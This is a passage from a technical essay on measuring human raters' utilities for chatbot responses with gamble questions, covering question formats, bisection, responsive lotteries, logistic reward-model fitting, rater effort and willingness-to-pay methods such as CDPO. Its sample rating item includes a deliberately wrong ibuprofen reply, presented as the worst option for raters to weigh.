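| Format | What the rater is asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | At what probability p of B, with W otherwise, is the gamble as good as x for certain? | u(x) = p |
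| Certainty equivalent | Which response x for certain is as good as a gamble with a stated probability p of B and W otherwise? | u(x) = p |
| Lottery equivalent | At what probability q of B is the gamble as good as a stated probability r of x, with W otherwise in both? | u(x) = q / r |
| Bound query | Do you prefer x for certain or a gamble with a stated probability p of B and W otherwise? | u(x) ≥ p if x; u(x) ≤ p if the gamble |

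A standard gamble gives an exact utility from a single answer, but Hui and Boutilier consider the question "practically impossible to answer with confidence". Careful instructions may help. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for a better response, and explained that at any higher price a rater should prefer to keep the money and get the worse response. Instructions for a standard gamble could likewise ask for the lowest chance of the best response at which the rater would still take the gamble.

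The certainty equivalent works well for money because the developer can adjust a sum by any amount. Responses come in a limited set, which may not include one that exactly matches the gamble. But the rater only has to understand one gamble. A rater who sorts ten responses into those better and those worse than a 50–50 gamble has, in effect, answered ten bound queries at p = 0.5.

The two formats can also be used to check each other. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* describes experiments in which people answer one kind of question and later a linked question of the other kind. If a rater finds the pharmacist referral as good as a 60% gamble, they should answer 60% when later asked which probability makes the gamble as good as the referral. Without random error, even a rater who weights probabilities unevenly should give matching answers, so consistent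 mismatches point to some other problem.

A lottery equivalent replaces the sure option with a second gamble. Suppose r is 50% and the rater is indifferent when q is 35%. Then 0.35 = 0.5 × u(x), so x has a utility of 0.7. *Lottery Equivalents* recommends this format because people tend to value certainty for its own sake, which makes utilities from conventional questions depend on the probabilities used. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) found that expected utility described choices well when the gambles were far from certainty, but failed near certainty for about 40% of subjects. The question is harder to answer, however, because the rater must compare two gambles. Dividing by r also magnifies errors. With r at 50%, an answer that is off by 5 percentage points shifts the utility by 0.1.

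A developer can also give both options the same best and worst outcomes. *Equal Tails* finds experimentally that this makes the results of certainty and lottery equivalents consistent with those of the trade-off method, which is designed to cancel out probability weighting. In a question about responses, one option could give x with a probability of 80%, and B and W with a probability of 10% each. The other could give B with a probability of 66% and W otherwise. If a rater is indifferent between the two, then 0.1 + 0.8 × u(x) = 0.66, so u(x) is again 0.7.

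Bound queries are the most practical starting point because the rater only has to make a choice. Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, argues that choosing between a sure option and a stated gamble is easier than searching for a point of indifference, and that a statistical model can allow for uncertain answers. The same yes-or-no form works for lottery equivalents. If a rater prefers a 50% chance of x to a 35% chance of B, and both gambles otherwise give W, then u(x) is at least 0.7. A developer could use ordinary bound queries for most responses and repeat some without a sure option to see whether certainty affects the answers.

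Singpurwalla also suggests replacing the two extreme anchors with the responses ranked just above and below x. This makes it easier to keep the utilities in the right order. But each utility then depends on earlier answers, and *Lottery Equivalents* warns that such chains can carry a bias forward and even magnify it. A few of these questions are still useful as a check. For example, if two responses have utilities of 0.8 and 0.4 on the original scale, the rater should be indifferent between getting the second for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of W.

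### Choosing the probabilities

A developer can halve the remaining range with every bound query by always asking about its midpoint. Suppose the pharmacist referral has a true utility of 0.7 and the rater makes no mistakes.

| Question | Probability of the best anchor | Choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Referral | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Referral | 0.625 to 0.75 |
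| 4 | 0.6875 | Referral | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | Gamble | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

After five questions the range is 1/32, or about 0.03, wide. Its midpoint is 0.703, which can be off by at most 1/64.

Now suppose the rater misreads the first question and takes the gamble. The range becomes 0 to 0.5, and the developer never asks about anything above 0.5. The rater correctly chooses the referral in the next four questions, and the range narrows to 0.469 to 0.5. The estimate is 0.484 instead of 0.7, but the range is as narrow as it would be without the mistake. None of the answers contradict each other, because a developer using bisection never asks a question whose answer is already implied by earlier ones.

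If the rater makes only one mistake, the search ends right next to the probability used in that question, so the error in the estimate depends on how far that probability was from the true utility. A mistake on the fourth question, where 0.6875 was very close to 0.7, would have given an estimate of 0.672. Raters are most likely to go wrong on close calls like this, so most mistakes should do little harm. Careless mistakes on easy questions do more harm. If a rater answers each question correctly 90% of the time, the chance of five correct answers is only 59%.

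An easy safeguard is to repeat an early question when all later answers go the same way, as they did after the misread question. The developer can also stop sooner. Hui and Boutilier used only multiples of 10% and stopped once the range was no wider than 0.1, which takes at most four questions per outcome. They expected questions to become harder as the range narrowed, and some of their participants contradicted earlier answers.

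Singpurwalla instead proposes asking about a spread of probabilities chosen in advance, then estimating the probability at which the rater would take the gamble half the time. This takes more questions, but one wrong answer no longer rules out half the scale.

### Showing the probabilities

A developer can show a 70% chance as a percentage, a frequency ("70 in 100") or an icon array, such as a grid of 100 squares with 70 in one colour and 30 in another. In any format, the question should give the chances of both replies, so that the rater does not have to work out the 30% risk. Rounding to whole percentages also helps, since the difference between 71.875% and 72% is much smaller than the final range.

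Stating a probability as a frequency can change the gamble. "Seven in ten users will get the excellent reply" describes seven people helped and three harmed, not one person facing a 30% risk. A rater could reasonably refuse the first and accept the second. "A computer will draw one number from 1 to 100, and the user gets the excellent reply if it is 70 or lower" keeps the frequency but makes clear that there is only one draw.

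Hui and Boutilier also let people experience the probabilities. Participants completed ten formatting tasks with a random mixture of the best and worst toolbars, then ten with the toolbar in question, and then said which they preferred. A developer could similarly show raters ten sample draws. If the chance of an excellent reply is 70%, ten draws will often not contain exactly seven excellent replies unless the developer fixes the number, as Hui and Boutilier did.

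A check can identify raters who have trouble with probabilities. In a different task, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked people for the chance that one text-generation system was better than another, then for the chance that the second was better than the first. They excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%. For gamble questions, the developer can ask raters to choose between a 60% and an 80% chance of the same excellent reply, with the same harmful reply otherwise. Anyone who prefers the 60% chance has probably misunderstood the question.

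### Real draws and responsive lotteries

Raters lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question carelessly. Carrying out the draw gives them a reason to answer truthfully, but Feige and Tennenholtz point out that if we do this after every question, what people have already received may change what they want next.

The developer can avoid this by carrying out the rater's choice on just one question, picked at random, but this does not work well with bisection, because a rater can lie to get better gambles later. Suppose the sure response has a utility of 0.4. A rater who answers five bisection questions truthfully has an expected utility of about 0.43. If the rater falsely chooses the sure response at 50%, the next gambles are at 75%, 63%, 56% and 53%, and accepting them raises the expected utility to about 0.57. Fixing the list of probabilities in advance removes this incentive.

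Feige and Tennenholtz propose a single draw whose probabilities depend on the utilities that the person reports. They call this a responsive lottery. With three responses, the rater ranks them and reports a utility x for the middle one, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. One of their rules then draws a response with these probabilities:

- worst: (1 − x)² / 6
- middle: (1 + 2x) / 6
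- best: (4 − x²) / 6

If the middle response has true utility u and the rater reports x, the expected utility of the draw is [u(1 + 2x) + 4 − x²] / 6. Its derivative with respect to x is (u − x) / 3, which is zero only when x = u, so reporting the true utility maximizes expected utility. For a rater with u = 0.7, an honest report gives the worst response a 1.5% chance, the middle one 40% and the best one 58.5%, for an expected utility of 0.865. Reporting 1 would reduce the worst response's chance to zero but lower the expected utility to 0.85.

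The incentive to report truthfully is weak for small errors. Misreporting by d lowers the rater's expected utility by d² / 6, so an error of 0.1 loses less than 0.002 of the difference in utility between the best and worst responses. The argument also assumes that the rater maximises expected utility. Someone who gives small probabilities too much weight may overstate x to avoid the 1.5% risk, and the developer would record the overstatement as the rater's true utility.

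Every truthful rule of this kind must sometimes deliver the worst response. Under the rule above, the chance of this reaches 1/6 when the rater reports a utility of 0. A rater who receives it may regret not having reported 1, which would have ruled it out. Feige and Tennenholtz mention that the developer could give the rater's favourite most of the time and use the lottery otherwise, but this weakens the incentive further. For practical use, they recommend about four options and sliders that update a pie chart of the chances as the rater moves them.

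For medical advice, a real draw would mean knowingly sending some users a harmful answer. Sending it to the rater instead would be safe but pointless, since the rater has already read the correct one. Real draws suit cases where the rater wants the result and the worst outcome is harmless, such as choosing illustrations for the rater's own website. Whitfill and Slocum also relied on hypothetical payments, citing evidence from experimental economics that people's answers about willingness to pay do not differ greatly when the payments are real. That evidence does not show that the same holds for gambles.

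### A sample question

The following bound query uses the ibuprofen example at a probability of 70%. Before using it, a developer should have a pharmacist check the replies and their stated consequences.

> **The situation.** An adult with a cold asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a cold remedy. The remedy already contains ibuprofen, but the user hasn't noticed. The user will follow the chatbot's reply and won't look for other advice.
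>
> **Reply 1.** "Check the ingredients first. If the remedy already contains ibuprofen or a similar painkiller, such as aspirin or naproxen, don't take extra ibuprofen." The user reads the label and avoids a double dose.
>
> **Reply 2.** "I can't tell without knowing the remedy. Please ask a pharmacist before you combine them." The user avoids a double dose but has a headache until the pharmacy opens the next morning.
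>
> **Reply 3.** "Yes, you can safely take ibuprofen with any cold remedy." The user takes too much ibuprofen, has stomach pain for two days and then recovers fully.
>
> **Your choice.** Imagine that you decide how the chatbot replies to this user, this one time. Your decision doesn't affect any other user or whether the chatbot stays in service.
>
> - **Option A:** The user gets Reply 2 for certain.
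> - **Option B:** A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely. The user gets Reply 1 if the number is from 1 to 70 (a 70% chance) and Reply 3 if it is from 71 to 100 (a 30% chance).
>
> Which option would you choose for this user? If they seem equally good, you can choose either. No real user will receive these replies.

If the rater ranks Reply 1 highest and Reply 3 lowest, choosing Option A implies that the referral's utility is at least 0.7, and choosing Option B implies that it is at most 0.7. A developer who suspects that raters are drawn to Option A because it is certain can change Option A to a 50% chance of Reply 2 and Option B to a 35% chance of Reply 1, with Reply 3 otherwise in each case. Under expected utility, a rater who is not indifferent should choose the same letter as before.

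## Fitting a reward model to gamble choices

Because raters sometimes slip, a developer who wants to learn utilities from bound queries needs to know how probable each answer is for a rater with given utilities. In Chen and Liu's model, which adds a random error to each option's expected utility, the rater chooses the sure response y over a gamble between the anchors B and W when

u(y) + ε₁ > p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(W) + ε₂,

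where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors. If they are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing y is

σ(β[u(y) − p·u(B) − (1 − p)·u(W)]).

The number β is large when the errors are small. At p = 1 the gamble always gives B, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. When the anchors have utilities 1 and 0, the general formula simplifies to σ(β(u(y) − p)).

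As p rises, the rater becomes less likely to choose y. The utility of y is the value of p at which the rater chooses y half the time, and β determines how steeply the probability falls around that point. An ordinary comparison has no p to vary, so it can't separate the utility gap from β. If a rater picks one response over another 88% of the time, the utility gap could be 0.2 with a β of 10, or 0.8 with a β of 2.5.

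Chen and Liu point out that choices determine only the product of β and the utilities. We can separate the two because the anchors W and B have fixed utilities of 0 and 1. If the fitted products are 0 for W, 5.6 for the referral and 8 for B, then β is 8 and the referral's utility is 0.7. Asking the rater to compare W and B directly would hardly help to measure the gap of 8, because the rater would pick W only about once in 3,000 comparisons.

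A single reference point is not enough for this. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets labellers reject all the responses and gives rejection a reward of zero, which fixes the scale's zero but not its unit.

Separating β from the utilities matters most when some raters are more careful than others. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a Bradley-Terry model in which each annotator has a separate noise level reflecting their commitment to the task. Suppose two raters have the same utilities, but one has a β of 10 and the other has a β of 2.5. If the developer adds up their unscaled scores, the more careful rater counts four times as much. Dividing each rater's scores by the gap between the anchors removes this accidental weighting.

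### An example with eight answers

Suppose the referral has a true utility of 0.7. A developer asks a rater about eight probabilities chosen in advance, and the rater misreads the question at 50%.

| Probability of the best anchor | Choice | Fitted chance of choosing the referral |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Referral | 98% |
| 30% | Referral | 95% |
| 40% | Referral | 89% |
| 50% | Gamble | 78% |
| 60% | Referral | 62% |
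| 70% | Referral | 42% |
| 80% | Gamble | 25% |
| 90% | Gamble | 13% |

The likelihood of a pair of values for u and β is the product of the probabilities they give the eight observed choices. For the three gambles, that probability is one minus the number in the last column. A computer search finds the highest likelihood, 0.031, at u = 0.66 and β = 8. With the same β, a utility of 0.45 would make the choice at 50% unsurprising, but it would make the choices at 60% and 70% mistakes and lower the likelihood to 0.006. The same misreading at the start of a bisection search led to an estimate of 0.484.

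Eight answers still leave a lot of uncertainty. The approximate standard error is 0.12 for the utility and 5.5 for β.

Without the misreading, the rater would have chosen the referral up to 70% and the gamble from 80%. Any utility between 0.7 and 0.8 would fit perfectly, and the likelihood would keep rising as β grew. Chen and Liu set an upper limit on β to prevent this. A developer can also estimate one β from all of a rater's answers, so that a mistake on one response also limits the β used for the others. If a rater instead refuses gambles at 80% and accepts them at 20%, the best-fitting β is zero, which treats the answers as coin flips. This rater may have mixed up the options.

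### Adding gambles to the comparison loss

Most developers will have far more comparisons than gambles. A combined loss for a reward model r is

L = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − λ Σ log σ(sβ[u(y) − p]).

The first sum covers ordinary comparisons and the second covers gambles. The sign s is 1 if the rater chose the sure response and −1 if the rater chose the gamble, and λ sets how much each gamble counts. We also need a rule for turning rewards into utilities. The simplest is to rescale them so that the anchors are at 1 and 0:

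z(y) = (r(y) − r(W)) / (r(B) − r(W)).

If u is set equal to z, the spacing that the Bradley-Terry model infers from many comparisons will outweigh the gambles. An earlier example had a rater whose log odds were 1, 2 and 3, which makes z two thirds for the adequate response. If that rater's gambles imply a utility of 0.9, fitting to thousands of comparisons and fifty gambles will still give a utility close to two thirds unless λ is very large.

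Braziunas and Boutilier avoid this by using comparisons only to order responses. In their method, preferring y to y′ implies only that u(y) is at least u(y′), and bound queries provide the information about how far apart the utilities are. Their constraints assume error-free answers, but a reward model can also use the two kinds of query separately. The developer first fits r to the comparisons and then uses the gambles to fit an increasing curve from z to u. One simple choice is u = z^a, which keeps the anchors at 0 and 1. An exponent of 0.26 turns two thirds into 0.9, and an exponent of 4 turns it into 0.2. Because the curve has only one unknown, a modest number of gambles spread over many responses may be enough to estimate it.

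The curve assumes that responses with the same z have the same utility. This fails when serious errors are harder to spot than trivial ones. With enough gambles, a developer can instead train a separate output of the reward model to predict u directly.

Either way, the developer still needs the prompt weights, and can estimate them by fitting the same likelihood to choices between gambles across prompts. In the example of the letter and the medical advice, the probability of choosing the sure improvement to the letter is σ(β[w(letter) − p·w(medical)]).

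### Where the noise enters

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes standard reward learning as adding a Gumbel error to each response's utility. When an option is a gamble, the error could apply to the gamble as a whole, as in Chen and Liu's model, or to the utilities of the responses inside it. The second approach leads to random expected utility, in which the rater draws a new utility function for each question and maximises expected utility without error.

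For bound queries, the two models can give the same formula. With the anchors fixed, a rater with random expected utility chooses the referral whenever their utility for it at that moment is above p. If these utilities follow a logistic distribution centred on u, the probability of choosing the referral is again σ(β(u − p)). The eight answers above are therefore not evidence for one model over the other.

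The models do make different predictions about dominated gambles. The earlier check question offers a choice between a 60% and an 80% chance of the same excellent reply. If β is 8 and the error applies to each gamble as a whole, the rater picks the 60% gamble 17% of the time. Under random expected utility, the rater never picks it, as long as every utility function the rater might draw ranks the excellent reply above the harmful one.

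The two models also make different predictions when all the chances shrink. For a rater with a β of 8 and a utility of 0.8 for the referral, both models predict a 69% chance of preferring the referral to a 70% gamble. If the developer halves the chances, so that the choice is between a 50% chance of the referral and a 35% chance of the best reply, random expected utility still predicts 69%. The model that adds an error to each gamble predicts 60%, because the gap in expected utility halves while the errors stay the same size.

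Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that this makes additive noise a questionable version of expected utility. In one of their examples, a person never chooses a sure $10 over a 90% chance of $30. When both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 22.5%, the person chooses the $10 option 21% of the time. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random expected utility*, proved that choice frequencies under random expected utility satisfy a version of the independence axiom, so mixing both options with the same third lottery leaves the frequencies unchanged.

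Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each individual's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the two models differ in which of the rater's preferences do. Under random expected utility, the rater's preferences satisfy the axioms at every moment, but their utilities change over time. Under additive noise, the rater has stable underlying preferences that satisfy the axioms, but the preferences they act on almost never do.

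In practice, the choice of model affects the fit in three ways:

- **Mixed formats.** A 50% chance of x against a gamble on B carries less information under additive noise, because the errors are larger relative to the gap. A developer who uses the wrong model will misjudge β and give some answers too much weight. The point at which the rater is equally likely to choose either option doesn't depend on this. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that in a broad class of noisy expected utility models, scaling down the chances never moves a choice frequency from one side of 50% to the other. Estimates from questions on both sides of that point are therefore safer than estimates that rely on the steepness of the curve.
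- **Dominated choices.** Under random expected utility, a single dominated choice has probability zero and makes the whole likelihood zero. The developer can allow for careless answers by assuming, for example, that raters choose at random 2% of the time.
- **Averages.** If utilities vary, the 50% point gives their median, while a policy's expected utility depends on their mean. With utilities between 0 and 1, the mean equals the share of sure choices averaged evenly over all values of p. Suppose half of all raters give the adequate response a utility of 0.9 and half give it 0.2. Averaged over all values of p, they choose it 55% of the time, which matches their mean utility of 0.55. A single logistic curve describes this group badly, since exactly half choose the sure response at every probability between 20% and 90%.

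### Testing an existing reward model

A developer who already has a reward model can check whether its scores predict gamble choices. The test needs prompts with clear anchors and some responses in between. For each response, the developer calculates z from the existing scores and asks raters bound queries at probabilities near z, since almost any model can predict the answers at probabilities far from z. The developer then fits only β on half of the answers and predicts the other half.

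For example, if z is two thirds and β is 8, the model predicts that raters will choose the adequate response over an 80% gamble 26% of the time. If the response's utility is really 0.9, they will choose it 69% of the time.

To find the cause of a failure, the developer can fit two more flexible models to the same half of the answers. One fits a curve from z to u, and the other gives each response its own free utility. If the curve makes the predictions accurate, the reward model has the order right but the spacing wrong, and the curve corrects the spacing. If the predictions improve only with free utilities, no single curve can correct the scores. Some differences between responses may matter more than their visibility suggests, or the reward model may misjudge these responses. The developer can check for misjudgment by testing whether the reward model predicts ordinary comparisons between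 the responses.

If even free utilities predict badly, the raters may be inconsistent, or their choices may not fit expected utility. Repeating some questions shows how much of the error comes from inconsistency. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits the same logistic formula to language models' own choices, and recommends checking that a fitted utility model predicts behaviour well before using it to interpret attitudes to risk.

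Bound queries alone cannot detect probability weighting. A rater who treats a 70% chance as if it were 60% still switches at some probability, and that probability is fitted as the utility. Some of the held-out questions should therefore have no sure option. If predictions fail only on those questions, the developer has a reason to run proper tests of the common ratio effect, or to try a model based on cumulative prospect theory, which allows for probability weighting.

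Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a related test on language models' preferences. They asked the models to choose between two outcomes at a time, each described in text, and used the choices to fit a utility to each outcome. They also fitted a utility to each lottery, as if it were a single outcome, and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. The average gap was smaller for larger models. A developer could do the same with human raters by estimating a score for each gamble and comparing it with the average score of its responses. This doesn't assume in advance that the raters' choices follow expected utility.

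As of December 2026, there appears to be no published dataset of human choices between gambles over language-model responses, so it is unknown whether existing reward models would pass. The closest human data are the payments that Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to state. They propose training the reward model to match these amounts by minimising squared error. This method needs no β, but it doesn't show which risks raters would accept.

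### Choosing the next probability

The Fisher information of an answer measures how much the answer is expected to narrow down an estimate. For the utility in a bound query, it is β²q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing the sure response. This is highest when q is 50%, so the best question sets p to the current estimate of the utility. If β is 8, the information is 16 when p equals the utility and about 5 when they differ by 0.3.

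The developer learns nothing about β by always asking at that point, because the rater would choose each option half the time whether β was 2 or 20. Chen and Liu discuss D-optimal design, which chooses questions to minimise the joint uncertainty about all the unknowns. For one response, this means alternating between two gamble probabilities, one at which the rater would choose the sure response 82% of the time and one at which they would choose it 18% of the time. After the eight answers above, these probabilities are about 47% and 85%. Both depend on the current estimates, so the developer should recalculate them as answers arrive.

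With several responses to one prompt, the unknowns are β and a utility for each response between the anchors. Ten such responses require at least eleven different bound queries. Each response must appear in at least one query, and at least one response must appear at two different probabilities. Repeating a query makes an estimate more precise but can't determine a new unknown. Chen and Liu recommend choosing each new query to cover the combination of utilities that earlier queries covered least.

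Even with good questions, many answers are needed. If β is 8, reducing the standard error of one response's utility to 0.05 takes at least 25 answers, since 25 × 16 = 400 = 1/0.05². Chen and Liu's error bound grows with the square root of N/K, where N is the number of distinct outcomes and K is the number of answers. If every gamble introduces a new response, N grows as fast as K and the bound does not shrink. A reward model has to avoid this by sharing information between similar responses.

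Adaptive questions can also lose their advantage over random ones. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two adaptive methods with random questions, using simulated people who answered moral comparisons. One of the two methods, a Bayesian one, still learned faster than random questioning when people made more mistakes on close calls. But if people's preferences themselves varied from answer to answer, as in random expected utility, adaptive questions helped only when the variation was small. They also lost their advantage when the fitted model had the wrong form, or when there were many features and preferences changed drastically partway through. A developer can guard against this by choosing p at random for a fixed share of questions, and can use some of those answers as the held-out data for the prediction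 test.

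## What gamble questions cost raters, and the cheaper alternatives

A gamble question takes longer than an ordinary comparison because the rater has to read three responses instead of two and weigh a probability. Most experience with standard gambles comes from health economics, where interviewers ask people what risk of death they would accept for a chance of a cure. The closest measurements for judgments about software come from Hui and Boutilier's study of toolbars that suggest text formatting.

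### Time, fatigue and inconsistency

Thirteen of their participants answered bound queries from written descriptions and screenshots. The study covered 18 outcomes, which combined suggestion quality, number of icons and task difficulty. Two outcomes served as anchors, and the other 16 needed at most four questions each. Sessions averaged 30 minutes, so a question took at least 28 seconds on average, including explanations. These participants didn't seem tired, but they sometimes contradicted themselves, and the researchers often had trouble explaining the questions. People had to understand the toolbar's features, compare a mixture of toolbars with a single one, and imagine using each many times.

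Eight other people tried both options before each choice. They needed little explanation, but every question involved 20 formatting tasks. Their two-hour sessions were split into two sittings, and they tired early and needed breaks. They also gave most of the toolbars higher utilities than people who had only read about them. Hui and Boutilier suspect that people who merely imagine a toolbar underestimate how much it helps over many uses, though they acknowledge that their experiment can't show which utilities are closer to the truth. With only 21 people in the two groups, the size of the difference is also uncertain.

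Hui and Boutilier then tried two compromises. In the first, people practised with the toolbars and then answered written questions. This took 30 minutes in total and made the questions easier to understand, but utilities were lower than with descriptions alone, perhaps because a short practice showed people the effort of searching through icons before they saw the benefits. In the second, people practised and then answered five hands-on questions before the written ones. This took an hour and produced utilities close to those from the fully hands-on version. Participants could also refer to their first five answers when answering later questions. A developer could likewise show raters sample draws in only the first few gamble questions.

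Raters can work faster if they answer several related questions at once. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), online participants valued 28 prospects, half of them lotteries, in a median of 27.5 minutes, or just under a minute per prospect, including the instructions and a survey. For most prospects, they filled in a price list, a table that offers the same prospect in every row against a sure amount that rises by $1 per row. They marked the row where they would switch to the sure amount. For a prize of $25, one list finds the value to within $1, while bisection would need four or five questions. A list of rising probabilities could find the value of a response in the same way.

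The format can affect the answers, however. When Oprea asked people to name a value instead of filling in a list, their valuations changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk. A developer who uses both lists and single questions should therefore check that both formats give the same utilities.

### Whether difficulty causes the anomalies

Oprea mainly wanted to find out why people's valuations of lotteries depart systematically from expected value. If the cause is that lotteries are hard to evaluate, clearer questions and better training might bring raters closer to the individual premise of Harsanyi's theorem. But if it is how people feel about risk, raters will keep violating that premise however clear the question is.

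Each lottery in the experiment consisted of 100 boxes and paid the participant the contents of one box drawn at random. For example, 90 boxes might contain $25 and the other 10 nothing. Oprea also created a riskless "mirror" of each lottery, which had the same boxes but paid the average of their contents. In this example the mirror pays $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

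Participants undervalued lotteries with likely gains and overvalued those with unlikely gains, and did the reverse with losses. Economists call this the fourfold pattern and usually attribute it to probability weighting. The pattern was about 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who deviated more from expected value in this way with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62, and only 14% of participants showed the pattern for lotteries alone. The pattern was also stronger among people who answered quickly or inconsistently. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to complexity.

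Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data in 2025. As Simonsohn explains on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, they found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The median valuations of the other 25% matched expected value for mirrors and followed the fourfold pattern for lotteries. They also found that 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25.

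Simonsohn adds that careless answers can look like probability weighting. Someone who picks a row near the middle of the list will overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. The same could happen to raters who state an indifference probability on a slider. If 20% of raters move the slider at random and average 0.5, a response with a utility of 0.9 would average 0.82 across all raters, and one with a utility of 0.1 would average 0.18.

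Bound queries are less vulnerable to this. If the same 20% choose at random between the response and a 90% gamble, and the careful raters are evenly split, half of all raters still choose the response. The careless answers flatten the fitted curve but don't move its midpoint.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) points out that the re-analysis also switched from means to medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors still deviated from expected value in the direction of the fourfold pattern, and individual deviations for mirrors and lotteries were still strongly correlated. Oprea also argues that the comprehension questions were meant to teach. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last. He thinks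 most of the errors came from low effort.

These findings are compatible. Most participants who made no comprehension errors valued mirrors correctly, and those who got them wrong mostly erred in the same direction, which pulled the mean away from expected value. The two sides disagree more about what to call the errors, since Oprea counts low effort as a response to complexity and Simonsohn treats it as measurement error. Either way, a developer should expect hurried raters to give answers that resemble probability weighting.

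In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that riskless choices can show these patterns but rejects Oprea's conclusion. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed prospect theory in 1979, already considered the patterns irrational and derived them from general features of perception. Finding them in riskless choices therefore supports their account, and complexity helps explain probability weighting but doesn't replace it. Predicting which gambles a rater will accept requires modelling the weighting, whatever causes it.

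More recent evidence suggests that some violations persist even when people understand the question. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The researchers either emphasised that the riskless tasks involved no risk or looked only at tasks that participants had understood. Either way, the common ratio effect remained strong in choices between lotteries and became much weaker in the riskless versions. Since this effect violates the independence axiom, better instructions alone are unlikely to make all raters satisfy the individual premise.

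In the study, checks of whether participants understood the task missed a substantial share of the objectively bad choices in riskless tasks, so a rater who passes may still answer badly. Participants often reported low confidence because the outcome was uncertain or because they found the options almost equally good, so low confidence is not a reliable sign of a mistake. Since answers near indifference are the most informative, discarding low-confidence answers could remove some of the most useful data.

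### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgments from five labelers, who estimated that stating an amount added 6–10% to the time for each comparison. The labelers earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for accuracy. For a question about common data structures, one response listed several and the other contained only a spreadsheet error message. The labeler valued the difference at 6.34. The difference between two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

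Some labels in the dataset are amounts of money. For others, Whitfill and Slocum set the value of a reference improvement to 1 and asked labelers to value other improvements relative to it. Each training example has a label from only one person, so agreement between labelers can't be measured on the training data. On a small separate set, agreement was about 67%.

The added information helped predict labels on new examples. A model trained on the stated amounts had a mean squared error 56% lower than one trained on ordinary choices. But the first model was trained to predict these amounts, while the second had no information about their scale. A fairer test would rescale the second model's reward gaps to fit the amounts as well as possible. Without that step, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from more accurate relative sizes of the reward gaps.

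Whitfill and Slocum then compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a version that uses the stated amounts, called CDPO, in three experiments:

- **Choosing between two models.** Labelers judged individual responses and then chose between two models that differed on just three prompts. CDPO favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.
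- **Simulated labels.** A reward model played the role of the rater and supplied exact reward gaps. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Human labels contain far more noise, so this is closer to an upper limit on the benefit.
- **Human labels.** Both methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO. When larger stated amounts counted for more, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on matters of style, by 55.6% to 66.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 and DPO won 3.8%.

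The human results fit the idea that CDPO gives up small improvements for larger ones, but they are also sensitive to the training settings. CDPO's lead in producing the preferred response grew to 15 percentage points with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model, and disappeared with a stronger one. Scores on factual and academic benchmarks hardly differed between the methods.

To turn payments into utilities, Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is linear in money and that the value of money doesn't depend on the response. A $5 improvement then counts as much as five $1 improvements. This is plausible for a single rater and small sums, but an extra dollar means less to a wealthy rater than to a poor one. Dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation removes this difference, but it also removes any real difference in how much the raters care. Whitfill and Slocum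 can accept that loss because they want to recover one developer's preferences. For a developer who wants to add up many people's utilities, the division is another way of choosing the weights in Harsanyi's sum.

The assumption causes more trouble if we want the amounts to predict choices between gambles. Suppose a rater would pay $9 to replace a harmful response with an adequate one, and $1 more to get an excellent one. If utility is linear in money, the adequate response has a utility of 0.9 on a scale where the harmful response is 0 and the excellent one is 1. The rater should then give up the adequate response for any gamble between the other two with more than a 90% chance of the excellent one. But someone whose vNM utility is linear in money should also accept every small bet with a positive expected gain, and Bernheim and colleagues found that people are consistently averse to small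 risks even when they understand the task. A rater with this aversion might refuse a gamble with a 93% chance of the excellent response, even though the payments imply they should accept it.

### Judgments of whole systems

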